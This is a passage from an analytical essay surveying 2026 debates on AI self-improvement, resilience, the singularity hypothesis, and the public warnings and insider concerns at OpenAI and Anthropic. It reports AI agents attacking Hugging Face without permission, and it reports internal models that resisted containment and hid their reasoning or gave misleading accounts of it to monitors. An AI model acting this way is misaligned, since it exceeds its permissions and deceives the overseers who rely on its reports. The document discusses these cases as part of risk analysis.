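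### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan on slow institutions

A different criticism is that both priorities focus too much on the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation, STABL, built around this idea. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think people and organisations will determine how fast that transformation happens. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, and someone has to work out how to make them faster without making them unsafe.

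The view grew out of *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. The essay counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. In the newer piece, Kapoor and colleagues complain that AI executives and some of their fiercest critics both assume superintelligence will overcome every obstacle in society. As a result, the executives promise a century of progress in a few years, and the critics concentrate on slowing AI down.

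Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that still work when a model is misaligned or used maliciously. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these defences. For example, good backups better protect a hospital against both a criminal using AI and an AI agent acting without human direction.

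Kapoor and colleagues take self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. Most tests use tasks where success is easy to check, and they see rapid progress on those but much less on open-ended work. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

The argument about institutions is convincing for medicine but weaker for AI research. A drug has to pass through trials, regulators and hospitals, whereas a company can use a better training method the day after its agents find it. METR's doubling was on well-specified tasks, where Kapoor and colleagues expect fast progress, so the two findings are compatible. Neither establishes how much of AI research is open-ended. Favaro and Clark think most AI research consists of making things larger and fixing what breaks. If they are right, agents could greatly speed up research even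 if reviewers still reject the agents' papers.

Slow adoption also gives little protection against agents that act without permission. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though it had not adopted them. But Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and contained it on its own systems, which is a good example of what resilience can achieve.

It is less certain that resilience is still the most neglected defence. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". The money has been committed, not necessarily spent, and the label could cover almost anything, but the sum is very large for a neglected subject.

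### Thorstad's doubts about explosive growth

If self-improvement cannot lead to explosive growth, there is less reason to move attention towards it. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that their intelligence would then grow fast enough, and for long enough, to leave people far behind. Supporters of the singularity hypothesis often imagine a machine 100 or 1,000 times as intelligent as a person, or one as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse.

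Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that a period of fast growth is not enough. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and under a 1960 model, the accelerating growth would have led to an infinite population by 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Another of Thorstad's five reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips improved at a steady pace from 1971 to 2014, but by the end of that period, keeping up the pace took about 18 times as much research effort as at the start.

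The example of chips supports Thorstad's argument less than it appears to. Performance that doubles every two years doubles about 21 times in 43 years, while an 18-fold increase in research effort is about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with roughly five doublings of performance, which in Chan and colleagues' model is an r of about 5, far above the threshold of 1 for an explosion. Chip progress did not explode because chips could not do the research themselves, so the extra effort had to come from more people and money. Software may not behave like chips, and the estimates of r for software are much lower and fall on both sides of 1. Still, the chip figures imply that ideas can get much harder to find without preventing an explosion.

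It is fair of Thorstad to demand strong evidence before believing in an intelligence explosion. METR's measurements, which came more than two years later, are evidence of faster progress, but not of faster progress that lasts for decades. Deciding to prepare for an explosion requires less evidence, just as governments plan for floods they consider unlikely.

The scenario Thorstad argues against is also more extreme than most current warnings. Chan and colleagues' warning requires only that a few years of AI progress happen within months, and people could lose control of AI without any intelligence explosion. If Thorstad is right, the case for worrying about self-improvement is weaker, but much of the case for worrying about loss of control remains.

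### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics think that loss of control already gets too much attention. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and deal with present risks. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. The paper on the UN compact takes the perspective of poorer countries and argues that the focus on extinction encourages investment in wealthy countries while ignoring people who are already suffering. Its examples of present harm include misinformation in Kenya, which is misuse, so its objection is to speculation about catastrophes, whether from misuse or loss of control.

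Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were, or how much they would matter.

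The warnings of catastrophe raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, that concern rose slightly. In the second, people who had read the warnings rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that was close to statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce the drop. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

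This is good evidence that a frightening headline doesn't make people forget about bias or fraud. But Hoes and Gilardi measured only reactions to a few headlines in 2024. Although people can worry about two risks at once, a foundation can't spend the same money on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the agendas of institutions.

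There is some evidence that concern about AI catastrophe diverts money. Thorstad writes that the idea of explosive self-improvement contributed to a shift in charitable giving from global health to preventing catastrophe. That is a real loss for global health, but the money did not come from efforts against AI's present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* questions the claim that talk of extinction attracts investment to AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry about extinction.

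### The warnings of autumn 2026

The claim that loss of control gets too little attention is less true than it was in one respect. On September 6, 2026, Pachocki wrote that no AI company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep building larger models responsibly at full speed for long. Two days later Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

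Others soon added to the pressure. Hubinger supported Coxon and wrote that Anthropic had no solution for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was open to slowing down and hoped other companies would do the same. Chan and colleagues published their paper later that month. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, quotes their warning that once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close".

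Sceptics suspect AI companies of exaggerating these dangers to make their products seem all-powerful. That suspicion is reasonable about executives but less convincing about a researcher who resigns, and Coxon denied that his posts were a marketing stunt. Higgins (2026), in *Hyster-AI*, says fears of uncontrollable AI have no basis in reality but accepts that self-improvement is concerning on the face of it. Critics quoted by Scribner see self-improvement as mainly the automation of programming.

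A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), argues that Pachocki's position is contradictory. He says that people are increasingly unable to monitor advanced AI, but his solution is automated AI researchers, which people would also have to monitor. He also wants everyone to slow down while arguing that OpenAI needs better models to defend against other AI. The commentary concludes that a slowdown would keep China permanently behind. The first objection is a real difficulty, which Bowkis and colleagues also examined. The claim about China is an argument about who should bear the burden of a slowdown, and negotiators would have to address it in any agreement that includes China.

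#### Attention and action

Public attention is only the first step, and the companies did not slow their work when their leaders called for a slowdown. Constantin (2026) notes in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday on the day Pachocki's essay appeared. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's finding of a doubled pace alongside calls for a slowdown by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

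By late November, the worry had spread among employees. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for their monitors. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how representative they are, but their account of weakening oversight is consistent with what the UK AI Security Institute has published.

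One proposal is to stop releasing the most powerful models and use them only inside the companies. This would protect well against misuse, because criminals could not reach the models, but much less well against loss of control. The models could still do AI research, fewer outsiders could study them, and most of the law's requirements would never apply. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

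Those are real changes in the rules, but they came after the incidents, and most of the rules are still the companies' own. Tests have improved more slowly, and Anthropic's threshold for automated research still has no fixed test. Outsiders have the most trouble telling whether the companies have assigned more people and computing power to the problem, especially since Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of how it divides its computing power.
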